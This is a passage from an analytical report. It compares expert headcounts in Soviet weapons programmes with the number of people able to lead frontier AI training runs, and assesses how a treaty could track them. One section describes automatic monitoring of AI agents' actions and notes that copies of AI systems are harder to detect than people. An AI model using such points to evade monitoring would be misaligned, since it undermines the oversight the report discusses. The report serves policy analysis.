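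The 1999 figures may still overstate how many people were working. The Institute of Bioorganic Chemistry kept its 1,000 staff although its state funding had fallen to 5 per cent of the Soviet level. The Shikhany branch of GosNIIOKhT paid its staff nothing from March 1999 until at least September. Shalkovskyi found that few institutes had closed but many had shortened the working week or put employees on long leave. A scientist on long leave could be on the payroll in Moscow while earning a living elsewhere.

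However, scientists who lost their jobs kept their knowledge at first, so the cuts reduced the programme workforce much faster than the number of people with dangerous knowledge. One biologist told Smithson that the engineers who left had found work at biotechnology companies around Moscow, and that the scientists had gone into banks or the computer industry. The engineers probably kept most of their skills, since growing bacteria for a drug company is similar work, while the scientists who went into banking presumably lost theirs over time.

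### The scientists who went abroad

Smithson reports that some 300 former Biopreparat scientists had emigrated to the United States and Europe by 1995. Shalkovskyi, citing the Pentagon official Andrew Weber, gives 3,000 for 1992 to 1995. Both add that nobody knew how many had gone to worrying countries. The two statements are so similar that one figure probably has a zero too many or too few.

The lower figure, 300, is more believable than 3,000. The National Research Council reports that slightly over 2,000 people a year emigrated from Russia's whole science sector between 1990 and 1993. At that rate, about 8,000 would have left in four years. If the higher figure were right, 3,000 of them would have come from Biopreparat, a single network with about 40,000 staff. Shalkovskyi also cites an emigration rate of 20,000 scientists a year, which would make 3,000 less surprising. But he concludes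 from it only that "at least a few hundred" chemical and biological weapons scientists had left, which fits 300 better.

If the 300 all came from Biopreparat's 9,000 scientists and engineers, about 3 per cent of that group had emigrated to the West. The United States was happy to have these emigrants, including Ken Alibek, so they weren't the brain drain that officials feared.

The kind of brain drain that people feared involved much smaller numbers. At least five germ-warfare experts were reported to be working in Iran, and a US official told Smithson that scientists from the Gamaleya Institute in Moscow had also spent a year there from 1994. Russian biologists told her of colleagues who had gone to Iran to teach and do research on AIDS, including one from Obolensk who had since come home. They were convinced these colleagues did not know they were being recruited for weapons work. Another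 scientist knew of several people from a radiotechnical institute who had gone to North Korea.

A count of emigrants leaves out experts who helped other countries from home. The *New York Times* reported that Iran was also paying experts who had stayed in Russia, and Smithson warned that scientists could "moonlight by modem", sending what they knew by e-mail or fax. But Igor Domaradskij, a former director of Obolensk, wrote in an unpublished autobiography that he had offered his skills to China in March 1992 and received no answer.

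Shalkovskyi concluded that the brain drain was very limited, but his sources were newspapers, journals and websites, which would seldom report a successful secret recruitment. Still, hundreds of weapons scientists moving to Iran or Syria would have been hard to hide for a decade. The evidence supports a brain drain of dozens of people at most, though a few experienced biologists could have saved a new programme years of work.

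The risk also changed during the 1990s. Drawing on Dezhina's research, Shalkovskyi describes four waves of scientific emigration. The largest was in 1992 and 1993, but only 20 to 40 per cent of those emigrants kept working in science. Biologists, including virologists and geneticists, were typical of the wave from 1994 to 1998. From 1999 the emigrants were mostly young people who had never worked on an offensive programme.

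### Age and lack of practice

In the mid-1990s, several institute directors told the National Research Council that the average age of their scientists was over 50. A researcher at an aviation institute said that the older people stayed, often because they also had teaching posts, while the young and the best of the middle-aged left.

Most of the 5,000 senior biologists and 2,000 nuclear designers in the estimates of the 1990s must have retired or died by now, so those estimates are out of date as measures of current risk. Someone who was 50 in 1996 would be 80 in 2026, and even a scientist who was 30 when the Soviet Union collapsed would be 65.

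Nobody seems to have measured how quickly the survivors lost their skills. For illustration, suppose 5,000 people could do the work in 1991 and no one replaced them. If 5 per cent of those remaining dropped out each year through death, retirement or lack of practice, about 830 would be left in 2026, or about 125 if the rate were 10 per cent.

Conditions at the institutes suggest that some skills faded even among people who kept their jobs. GosNIIOKhT's budget fell to a tenth of its former size. At one institute near Moscow, unpaid scientists worked through the winter of 1999 in unheated laboratories. Some of the equipment would not run because the temperature was below 10°C, so biologists there could not get much practice.

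It is less clear whether the institutes kept their best people. According to a research institute in Austria quoted by the National Research Council, leading researchers were the first to leave. But Obolensk lost a much smaller share of its scientists with doctorates than of its total staff. Both could be true if managers protected senior posts but could not stop the few most employable people from leaving.

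Russia also trained replacements. Shalkovskyi believed that the defence ministry's own biological programmes had continued with sufficient funding. In 2001 the government began paying students of defence subjects scholarships four times as large as other students'. The number of people in Russia with weapons expertise today therefore depends mostly on what happened inside closed military institutes, and can't be worked out from the estimates from the 1990s.

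### A growing pool in AI

There is no public yearly count of AI training leaders, but the number of organisations that employ them has grown quickly. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model known to have taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. By mid-2025, twelve developers had trained one. If each had about 12 people able to lead a main part of the work, the number in such jobs rose from about 12 to about 144 in a little over two years. The number of people able to do this work probably grew more slowly, because some of them had already led smaller runs.

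The expertise needed to build a frontier AI model changes as the models advance, whereas the knowledge needed for a simple nuclear bomb is much the same as in 1945. Apart from deaths, the number of people who have led a frontier training run can only grow, but the number who could lead one now might not, because the runs have become so much larger.

Researchers often move between AI developers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes some leaving companies with more computing power for those with less, for example from OpenAI to Mistral, and others going the opposite way. Higher pay attracts researchers to the richest companies. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the gap is still about twofold after adjusting for prices in China. Epoch AI suspects that this pay gap is one reason most Chinese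 researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

Some leaders start companies instead. On 5 August 2026 both co-leads of Gemini, Google's main AI model, quit for a start-up called Discovery Loop (Constantin, *Google DeepMind shakeup*, 2026). Its founders are Jeff Dean, who had been at Google for 27 years, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. The company plans to automate machine learning research first, then work on fields such as chip design and drug discovery (The Indian Express, *Meet Discovery Loop, AI startup launched by Google DeepMind's top researchers*, 2026). Google is one of its investors.

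Such a move doesn't immediately change the number of experts in the world, but it may raise it later, because the founders teach new colleagues while Google promotes others to their old jobs. If Google had 12 training leaders and replaced two who left, 14 people would soon have experience leading its work.

FutureSearch, a forecasting service, counts 15 to 20 senior former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind at four newer companies: two at Safe Superintelligence, five to nine at Thinking Machines Lab, four at Discovery Loop and four or five at Ineffable Intelligence. The count is rough because FutureSearch's forecasts appear to be machine-written and a senior title does not prove that somebody has led a training run.

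A method can also reach other companies without anyone changing jobs. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several developers produced similar models within months, sometimes with several times less computing power. Epoch AI also cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team nearly reproduced within seven months, although little information about it was public.

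Even a developer that learned a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to copy it in a new training run. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs, so copying evidently hasn't spared them most of the research. Epoch AI doubts that copying could make up for a tenfold gap in computing power.

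The leading models now perform almost equally well when people compare their answers. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of one another in March 2026 on a rating scale borrowed from chess. Anthropic's best model scored 1,503 and DeepSeek's scored 1,424. By the usual chess formula, that 79-point gap means people would prefer Anthropic's answer about 61 per cent of the time.

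This is weaker evidence that expertise has spread than it may seem, because a company could catch up in the ratings by training its model on a rival model's answers, without having anyone who could have built the rival model. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using this method, called distillation, on its model, Claude.

### AI systems that do the research

The number of people needed to build a frontier model may fall even as the number able to build one rises. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the figure uses a scale devised by Epoch AI, running from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leads" is the second-highest level, at which the AI does most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. At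 the level below, the AI does large parts of the work under close direction. More than 90 per cent of the work was at one of these two levels.

None of it was at the highest level, where an AI system would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and build, test and deploy a solution without human involvement (Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*).

To make the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories and subcategories. Claude then studied how people and AI had done the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation (IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026)). For now, the 26 per cent figure is Anthropic's own claim, based on its own product's ratings, though the company has said it will bring in outside evaluators to check its main measures.

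Any bias could run in either direction. A high number makes Claude look impressive to customers and supports the Anthropic chief executive's call for the industry to slow down. Chan and colleagues point out that companies might instead understate automation to avoid government intervention. A rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months is too large to dismiss as rating error, but the exact level is unreliable.

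OpenAI made a similar claim in a September 2026 post, *Research acceleration*. It said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still direct the research. This is also the company's own measurement. Help Net Security, in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

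A figure of 26 per cent does not mean that Anthropic needs 26 per cent fewer researchers. Suppose 100 people do all the work, then AI takes over 26 per cent of it, and supervising that part takes a fifth of the time that doing it took. The same work would then need about 79 people. If the company kept all 100, it could do about 26 per cent more work. A company racing its rivals would probably keep them and might well hire more.

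Chan and colleagues similarly argue that automation might not reduce the headcounts they want companies to report until most of the change has already happened. They expect human work to become more valuable as AI improves, until AI can do all of it. Headcount could therefore stay high or rise as long as some essential step, such as choosing the direction of research, still needs people. It also rises and falls with funding and the job market.

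Human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a process that isn't sped up limits the gain from speeding up the rest. If review takes a fifth of the time on a project and gets no faster, the project can become at most five times faster, even if everything else takes no time.

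Leading a training run may be among the last things to automate. Chan and colleagues note that overseeing a large run can be particularly tricky, because researchers rely on rules of thumb and have to step in while it is under way. AI systems might help, but there is little data on how well they do this. They have made more progress in judging research ideas. In one early experiment, AI systems predicted which of two ideas would do better on standard tests, and sometimes beat human experts. AI systems with either skill might let a less experienced person do what only Luan's 150 people can do now.

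The Decoder reports an Anthropic scenario in which people still set the direction but a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. In that scenario, the 5,000 or so technical staff at today's top AI companies could in principle fill 50 such companies. These would be much harder to find than today's, since each would have fewer employees who might talk.

This is why Scher warns that head counts will be less useful to a treaty's inspectors once AI systems do most of the research. Anyone can copy an AI system, and a copy is harder to detect than a person, especially if the model is small enough to run on an ordinary computer. In August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, six times the draft treaty's estimate of technical staff at all the top companies. Many of the agents were probably doing small jobs, so they don't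 equal 30,000 researchers.

AI systems are easier to monitor than people in one respect. Anthropic says that an automatic monitor checks every action by these agents, a level of monitoring that no company could apply to its human staff. Scher thinks that closely monitoring AI systems would also raise fewer legal and moral objections. But such monitoring would work only at companies that had declared themselves to inspectors. To find a secret project, governments would need to track copies of capable models as well as people.

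### Laboratory novices with AI help

AI could also increase the number of people able to make a biological weapon by teaching skills that otherwise take years to acquire. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial of AI help for 153 people new to laboratory work. Those with AI help did not do significantly better on the trial's main measure than those without it.

That is the best evidence so far that a chatbot does not give a beginner a biologist's skills, but a trial of this size could miss a substantial effect. If half of the participants had AI help and one in ten of the others succeeded, AI help would have to raise the success rate to about 27 per cent for the trial to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference. An increase from 10 to 15 per cent would matter a great deal across a large population, but the trial would usually have missed it.

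Hong and colleagues also used AI models from mid-2025, and later models are considerably more capable. Nobody seems to have published a similar trial with 2026 models. The result therefore casts doubt on claims that AI had already created many new biological weapons experts by 2025, but it is much weaker evidence about the present.

AI may add more to the number of capable people by helping those with some training than by helping beginners. Esvelt arrived at his 2021 estimate of 5,000 people by assuming that only one in twenty of those with the relevant basic training were practised enough to succeed. If AI help raised that share to one in ten, the number would double to 10,000, even if no novices learned anything. A trial of novices can't show whether this is happening. Testing it would require participants who already had doctorates in biology but little practice in the particular techniques.

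## Can the four sets of numbers be compared?

In January 1992 Robert Gates counted one or two thousand Soviet weapon designers, about 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of the people he said were producing nuclear weapons. That November the British government counted 2,000 to 3,000 scientists with access to the most sensitive information, or 13 to 30 per cent of the scientists with some knowledge of weapons production (Hansard, 1992). The two counts are similar, so the percentages differ mainly because they are shares of different larger groups. The chemical, biological and AI estimates also start from different larger groups.

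The table shows the main estimates that have both a larger group and a smaller one. Two of the AI rows use figures from works about treaties and recruitment. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates the number of technical staff at the top AI companies. *How much technical talent is there?* (Schons, Bermejo and colleagues, 2026) looked for skilled machine-learning researchers at 403 IT consultancies, firms that other companies hire for computing work. The year listed is when someone gave the figure, which may be long after the period it describes.

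| Field | Year | Source | Larger group | Smaller group | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 1992 | Gates, in Heritage Foundation | nearly 1,000,000 people producing nuclear weapons | 1,000–2,000 able to design them | 0.1–0.2% |
| Nuclear | 1992 | Hamilton, in Hansard | 10,000–15,000 scientists with some knowledge of production | 2,000–3,000 with access to the most sensitive information | 13–30% |
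| Chemical | 1999 | Mirzayanov, in Smithson | 3,500 staff at GosNIIOKhT's Moscow branch | 500–600 scientists | 14–17% |
| Biological | 1999 | Alibek, in Smithson | about 40,000 staff at Biopreparat | 9,000 scientists and engineers | 22.5% |
| Biological | 2021 | Esvelt | 2,000,000 people with relevant doctorates | 5,000 able to make most known viruses with published instructions | 0.25% |
| AI | 2025 | Luan, in Heath, and Scher and colleagues | about 5,000 technical staff at top companies | under 150 people to trust with a very expensive training run | under 3% |
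| AI | 2025 | Baker and colleagues | 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 | 85 "core" contributors | 30% |
| AI | 2025 | Baker and colleagues | 529 contributors to Meta's Llama 3 | 222 "core" contributors | 42% |
| AI | 2025 | Baker and colleagues | 1,254 contributors to Google's Gemini | 712 "core" contributors | 57% |
| AI | 2026 | Schons and colleagues | 3,269,000 consultancy staff | about 1,100 skilled machine-learning researchers | 0.03% |

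### Why the percentages differ so much

If we divide the number of Gates's designers by the British total of 10,000 to 15,000 scientists, we get 7 to 20 per cent instead of 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. The share is higher because the British total leaves out guards, clerks and production workers.

The AI figures change in the same way. Luan's 150 people are at most 3 per cent of the technical staff at the top companies. But Gates may have included the nuclear industry's suppliers, so a comparable AI count might include chip companies. The ten in the draft treaty's notes employ 896,000 people. If we add them to the 5,000 technical staff, Luan's 150 are about 0.02 per cent of the total. Depending on which percentage it used, a newspaper could present AI expertise as more or less concentrated than nuclear expertise.

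Some of the percentages are similar only by chance. Biopreparat's 22.5 per cent falls within the British range of 13 to 30 per cent, but it is the share of all employees, including cooks and drivers, who were scientists or engineers. The British figure is the share of scientists who had access to secrets. In this report's terms, Biopreparat's figure is specialists as a share of the programme workforce, and Britain's is something like the critical core as a share of specialists.

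Multiplying the two kinds of share gives the critical core as a share of the workforce. If 22.5 per cent of a programme's staff were specialists and 13 to 30 per cent of those specialists were critical, the critical core would be 3 to 7 per cent of the workforce, about thirty times Gates's share. Gates probably defined the workforce more broadly than Alibek did, and perhaps the critical core more narrowly than the British did.

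Esvelt's 0.25 per cent is also close to Gates's figure, but it comes from his two assumed shares.

Even the three contributor lists, all from AI companies, are hard to compare. Baker and colleagues warn that the companies don't define the categories consistently. Google credits 712 people as core contributors to Gemini, about two and a half times as many as OpenAI credits with any role in GPT-4. Those 712 are 57 per cent of Gemini's contributors, so "core" presumably includes people Google could replace. Counts of the same list also differ. Baker and colleagues found 529 contributors to Llama 3 after leaving out external collaborators, while Scher and colleagues counted 559 authors.

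### Which comparisons hold

Comparing the sizes of groups in the same layer is more useful than comparing percentages. The critical core of the Soviet nuclear programme was roughly 1,000 to 3,000 people. US officials put the chemical core at 3,500, and an official at the Moscow science centre put the biological core at up to 5,000. For AI, Luan's figure is under 150, and the count that starts from organisations gives about 90 to 450.

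These figures suggest that fewer people can lead a frontier training run today than had critical knowledge in any one of the Soviet programmes. The Soviet figures cover only one state, so counting weapons experts in other countries would widen the gap.

But the gap may come more from how each source defines an expert than from the work itself. The American weapon designers whom MacKenzie interviewed counted 50 to 80 "good designers" in their own country, fewer than Luan's 150. AI expertise looks rarer if we apply Luan's standard to AI and Gates's to nuclear weapons, but not if we apply the American designers' standard to nuclear weapons.

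The same is true of the critical core's share of the specialists. The science centre official's figures for biology, 5,000 senior scientists and another 10,000 people with relevant skills, imply a share of one third. The British nuclear figure is 13 to 30 per cent, and Luan's figure for AI is under 3 per cent. But including the 500 or so valuable contributors Luan mentioned would raise the AI share to 13 per cent, the bottom of the British range. We can't tell whether AI expertise is more concentrated than nuclear expertise without deciding whether those 500 people belong in the core.

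The critical core in each of the four fields probably numbered in the hundreds or low thousands of people, but the estimates are not good enough to rank the fields.

### Which comparisons don't hold

The totals for a Soviet weapons workforce and the worldwide AI workforce include different kinds of worker. Biopreparat ran its own factories, so its 40,000 staff included many manufacturing workers. AI companies buy their chips from other firms and often rent their data centres, so many of the equivalent workers are employed by suppliers. Comparing Biopreparat with an AI company of 3,000 people therefore mostly shows how much manufacturing each did itself.

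The experts' employers also differed. The Soviet government employed all its weapons scientists and could restrict where they went, so its total is the number of experts one state might lose. AI developers compete for the same researchers, and a move from OpenAI to Anthropic doesn't change the world total. A Soviet designer's move to Iraq wouldn't have changed a world total either, but governments would have considered it a disaster.

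Another mistake is to compare people who once had a skill with people who have it now. Alibek's figure of 40,000 is for Biopreparat before the collapse. By the time Smithson published it in 1999, several of Biopreparat's main institutes had lost at least half their staff. Esvelt included everyone who had earned a relevant doctorate in the previous thirty years. Luan was talking about people he would trust with a training run in 2025. If he had used Esvelt's rule, he would have included people who left the field long ago.

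Esvelt's 5,000 people also aren't comparable to the Moscow official's 5,000 senior biologists, who had worked in a single state programme and many of whom could do only one part of the job. Esvelt's 5,000 are spread around the world, and almost none of them have worked on a weapon.

### Is a small number good news for a treaty?

Scher and colleagues think it is. They argue that there are so few top AI researchers that governments may be able to track what a significant fraction of them are doing. Their draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a tenth the size of the largest runs in 2024, and would restrict research that makes AI systems more capable. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics, possibly with their own governments watching. Inspectors would also monitor where these people worked and place auditors inside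 some organisations.

Their precedent for monitoring employment, the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, is weak. The centre dealt only with scientists who applied for grants, and it relied on their governments to vouch for them. Its record shows that an international body can keep in touch with thousands of willing experts, but not that it can find those who are avoiding it.

Scher and colleagues also suggest paying researchers, since a ban would put some of them out of work. This would be easier if there were few of them. Paying 150 people $10 million a year each, roughly what top OpenAI researchers were earning in 2025, would cost governments $1.5 billion a year. That is more than four times what donors put into the science centres' projects in seven years, but a tiny fraction of what AI companies spend on computing. The actual cost would probably be much lower, because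 a ban would also reduce what anyone else would pay for the work.

The three works that rate these methods differ on how effective they would be. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged whistleblower programmes and interviews "likely to be effective" against a well-resourced state that was trying to cheat, citing strong precedents for both methods.

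Baker and colleagues considered the same kind of opponent in July 2025 and rated whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence as having "unclear effectiveness". They judged whistleblower programmes to be simple, supported by precedent and ready to use, and interviews to be almost as easy. Intelligence agencies can work without the other state's permission, but their work is more adversarial, and a third country would find it hard to check their reports. A small country might have to rely on the United States and China to detect each other's violations.

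Scher took a middle position in 2026. He expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the best ways to find a secret project, with interviews just below them, but he isn't sure how easy it would be to verify a ban on frontier research. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because the best available method could still miss most secret projects.

The main objection is that a state would use a small, vetted group and keep it under surveillance. It could also divide the work so that few people understood the whole project. Baker and colleagues suggest having employees visit an office that the inspectors control, with every visit lasting the same time so that a whistleblower doesn't stand out. Inspectors would show each employee the company's declarations about that employee's work and ask whether they were true. Baker and colleagues concede that a state might still find enough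 loyal people willing to lie.

A state could also leave people off the list of employees to be interviewed, or send impostors. Inspectors could check people's publications and ask questions that only someone in that job could answer. But they would not notice a missing person if they had no idea how many people should be on the list.

A project with fewer members is less likely to have a whistleblower. If each member has a 1 per cent chance of reporting the project, as assumed earlier for illustration, there is an 18 per cent chance that at least one member of a 20-person project reports it.

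However, people other than the experts might talk. Baker and colleagues point out that an undeclared data centre also needs builders, maintenance and security staff, chip and power suppliers, and people who handle the money. If 200 of them knew enough to report it, and everyone had a 1 per cent chance of doing so, the chance of at least one report would rise from 18 per cent with the experts alone to 89 per cent. Most builders would not know that a data centre was illegal, so it would help to show them what their employer had declared.

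Watching a small group of experts probably works better in some specialities than in others. A state that wanted to defeat security features built into AI chips would probably need hardware security researchers. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States had 100 to 200 of these, including graduate students, and that only a handful of groups, which all knew each other, were very good at finding weaknesses. Another estimated that Europe had at least 200 serious researchers. Baker and colleagues think inspectors might be able to identify most of the leading researchers and give them a chance to report violations. But the two academics may not know about people who do the same work inside intelligence agencies.

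### How complete a register would have to be

Suppose a state needs 20 experts for a hidden AI project, knows who is on the inspectors' register, and can recruit only people who aren't on it. To make the project impossible, the inspectors must leave fewer than 20 experts off the register, so in a pool of *N* people they must track at least *N* − 19.

| Experts in the pool | Experts to track | Share of the pool | Experts missed by a register covering 90% |
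|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 131 | 87.3% | 15 |
| 1,000 | 981 | 98.1% | 100 |
| 10,000 | 9,981 | 99.8% | 1,000 |

If Luan's figure of 150 is right, a register that covered 90 per cent of the experts would miss 15 people, too few for a hidden team of 20. With a pool of 1,000 it would miss enough people for five such teams, and with a pool of 10,000 enough for fifty.

Inspectors would also have to know the size of the pool much more precisely than anyone does now. Suppose they registered 200 training leaders and believed that this was nearly all of them. If there were really 450, the top of the plausible range given earlier, they would have missed 250, which is enough for twelve teams.

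Some of the missing people might work at consultancies. Schons and colleagues, who were looking for people who could work on AI safety, estimated that the 403 consultancies employed 1,121 skilled machine-learning researchers, with an 80 per cent interval of 252 to 3,165. A register drawn up from the staff lists of the top AI companies would miss all of them. Even 252 researchers would be enough for twelve teams of 20.

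Most of these people probably couldn't lead a frontier training run. Schons and colleagues gave eight organisations, not all of them among the 403 consultancies, a three-day task that involved making a model forget some of what it had learned. Five earned at least a conditional recommendation, and three of those scored above 90 per cent. But even very good firms wanted a senior researcher from outside to set the direction. A hidden project could use such people as engineers and find its leaders elsewhere, so inspectors might do better to concentrate on the leaders.

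Finding the skilled people in a large workforce would be difficult. In tests on CVs that people had already rated, the screening method recognised 79 per cent of the skilled researchers and wrongly accepted 7.4 per cent of everyone else. At those rates, screening all 3.27 million consultancy staff would find about 890 of the 1,121 researchers and wrongly flag about 242,000 other people. The method might wrongly accept a much smaller share of ordinary consultants, since the test CVs included many people at AI companies. But even at a hundredth of the tested rate, it would wrongly flag almost three people for every researcher it found.

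### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation is too pessimistic in some ways because it assumes that any 20 untracked experts would be enough, when a project needs a mix of skills. If every team needed two pre-training leaders and a state had access to only 40 of them, inspectors could stop the project by tracking 39 of those people. Their list would still have to be almost complete, but it would be much shorter.

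A state also can't recruit from the whole world, and the pool would be much smaller if it could hire only people already working in its own country. The earlier count was 36 training leaders at Chinese companies, or 72 if China has six frontier developers instead of three. To leave fewer than 20 of them untracked, inspectors would need to track 17 of the 36 (47 per cent) or 53 of the 72 (74 per cent), which is far more achievable than 98 per cent. China could get around this limit on its pool by attracting researchers from abroad or promoting people who had never led a run.

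The calculation also assumes that the state knows who is on the register. It would if it had drawn up the register itself, as a treaty might require, but not if a foreign intelligence agency kept its own secret list. If such a list covered only a tenth of the experts, and the state recruited 20 people without regard to who was on it, the chance that none of them was listed would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. The state would probably choose obscure people, who are less likely to be on any list, so the chance would be higher. Even so, a partial secret list may be more useful than a fuller one that the state can see.

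Colleagues may notice when untracked people leave. If each of the 20 departures had an independent 5 per cent chance of prompting a colleague to tell the inspectors, the chance of at least one report would be 64 per cent. A government could reduce that chance by giving people a plausible new job, such as a post at a defence ministry. Some people might also refuse to join. If half of those approached refused, the project would have to approach about 40 people to recruit 20. All 40 would know that someone was recruiting, and the 20 who had refused would have less reason to keep quiet.

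The calculation is too optimistic in other ways. It treats anyone on the register as unavailable, but someone on it could still join a secret project. A state could keep a researcher on a declared company's payroll and have them work elsewhere. To catch this, inspectors would have to notice the deception in an interview, or the researcher would have to be willing to report it. Scher mentions polygraphs as a possible addition to interviews, but notes that scientists haven't shown that they are reliable for screening. He also warns that governments could misuse some of these methods for political repression. Researchers who feared that might be less willing to talk to inspectors.
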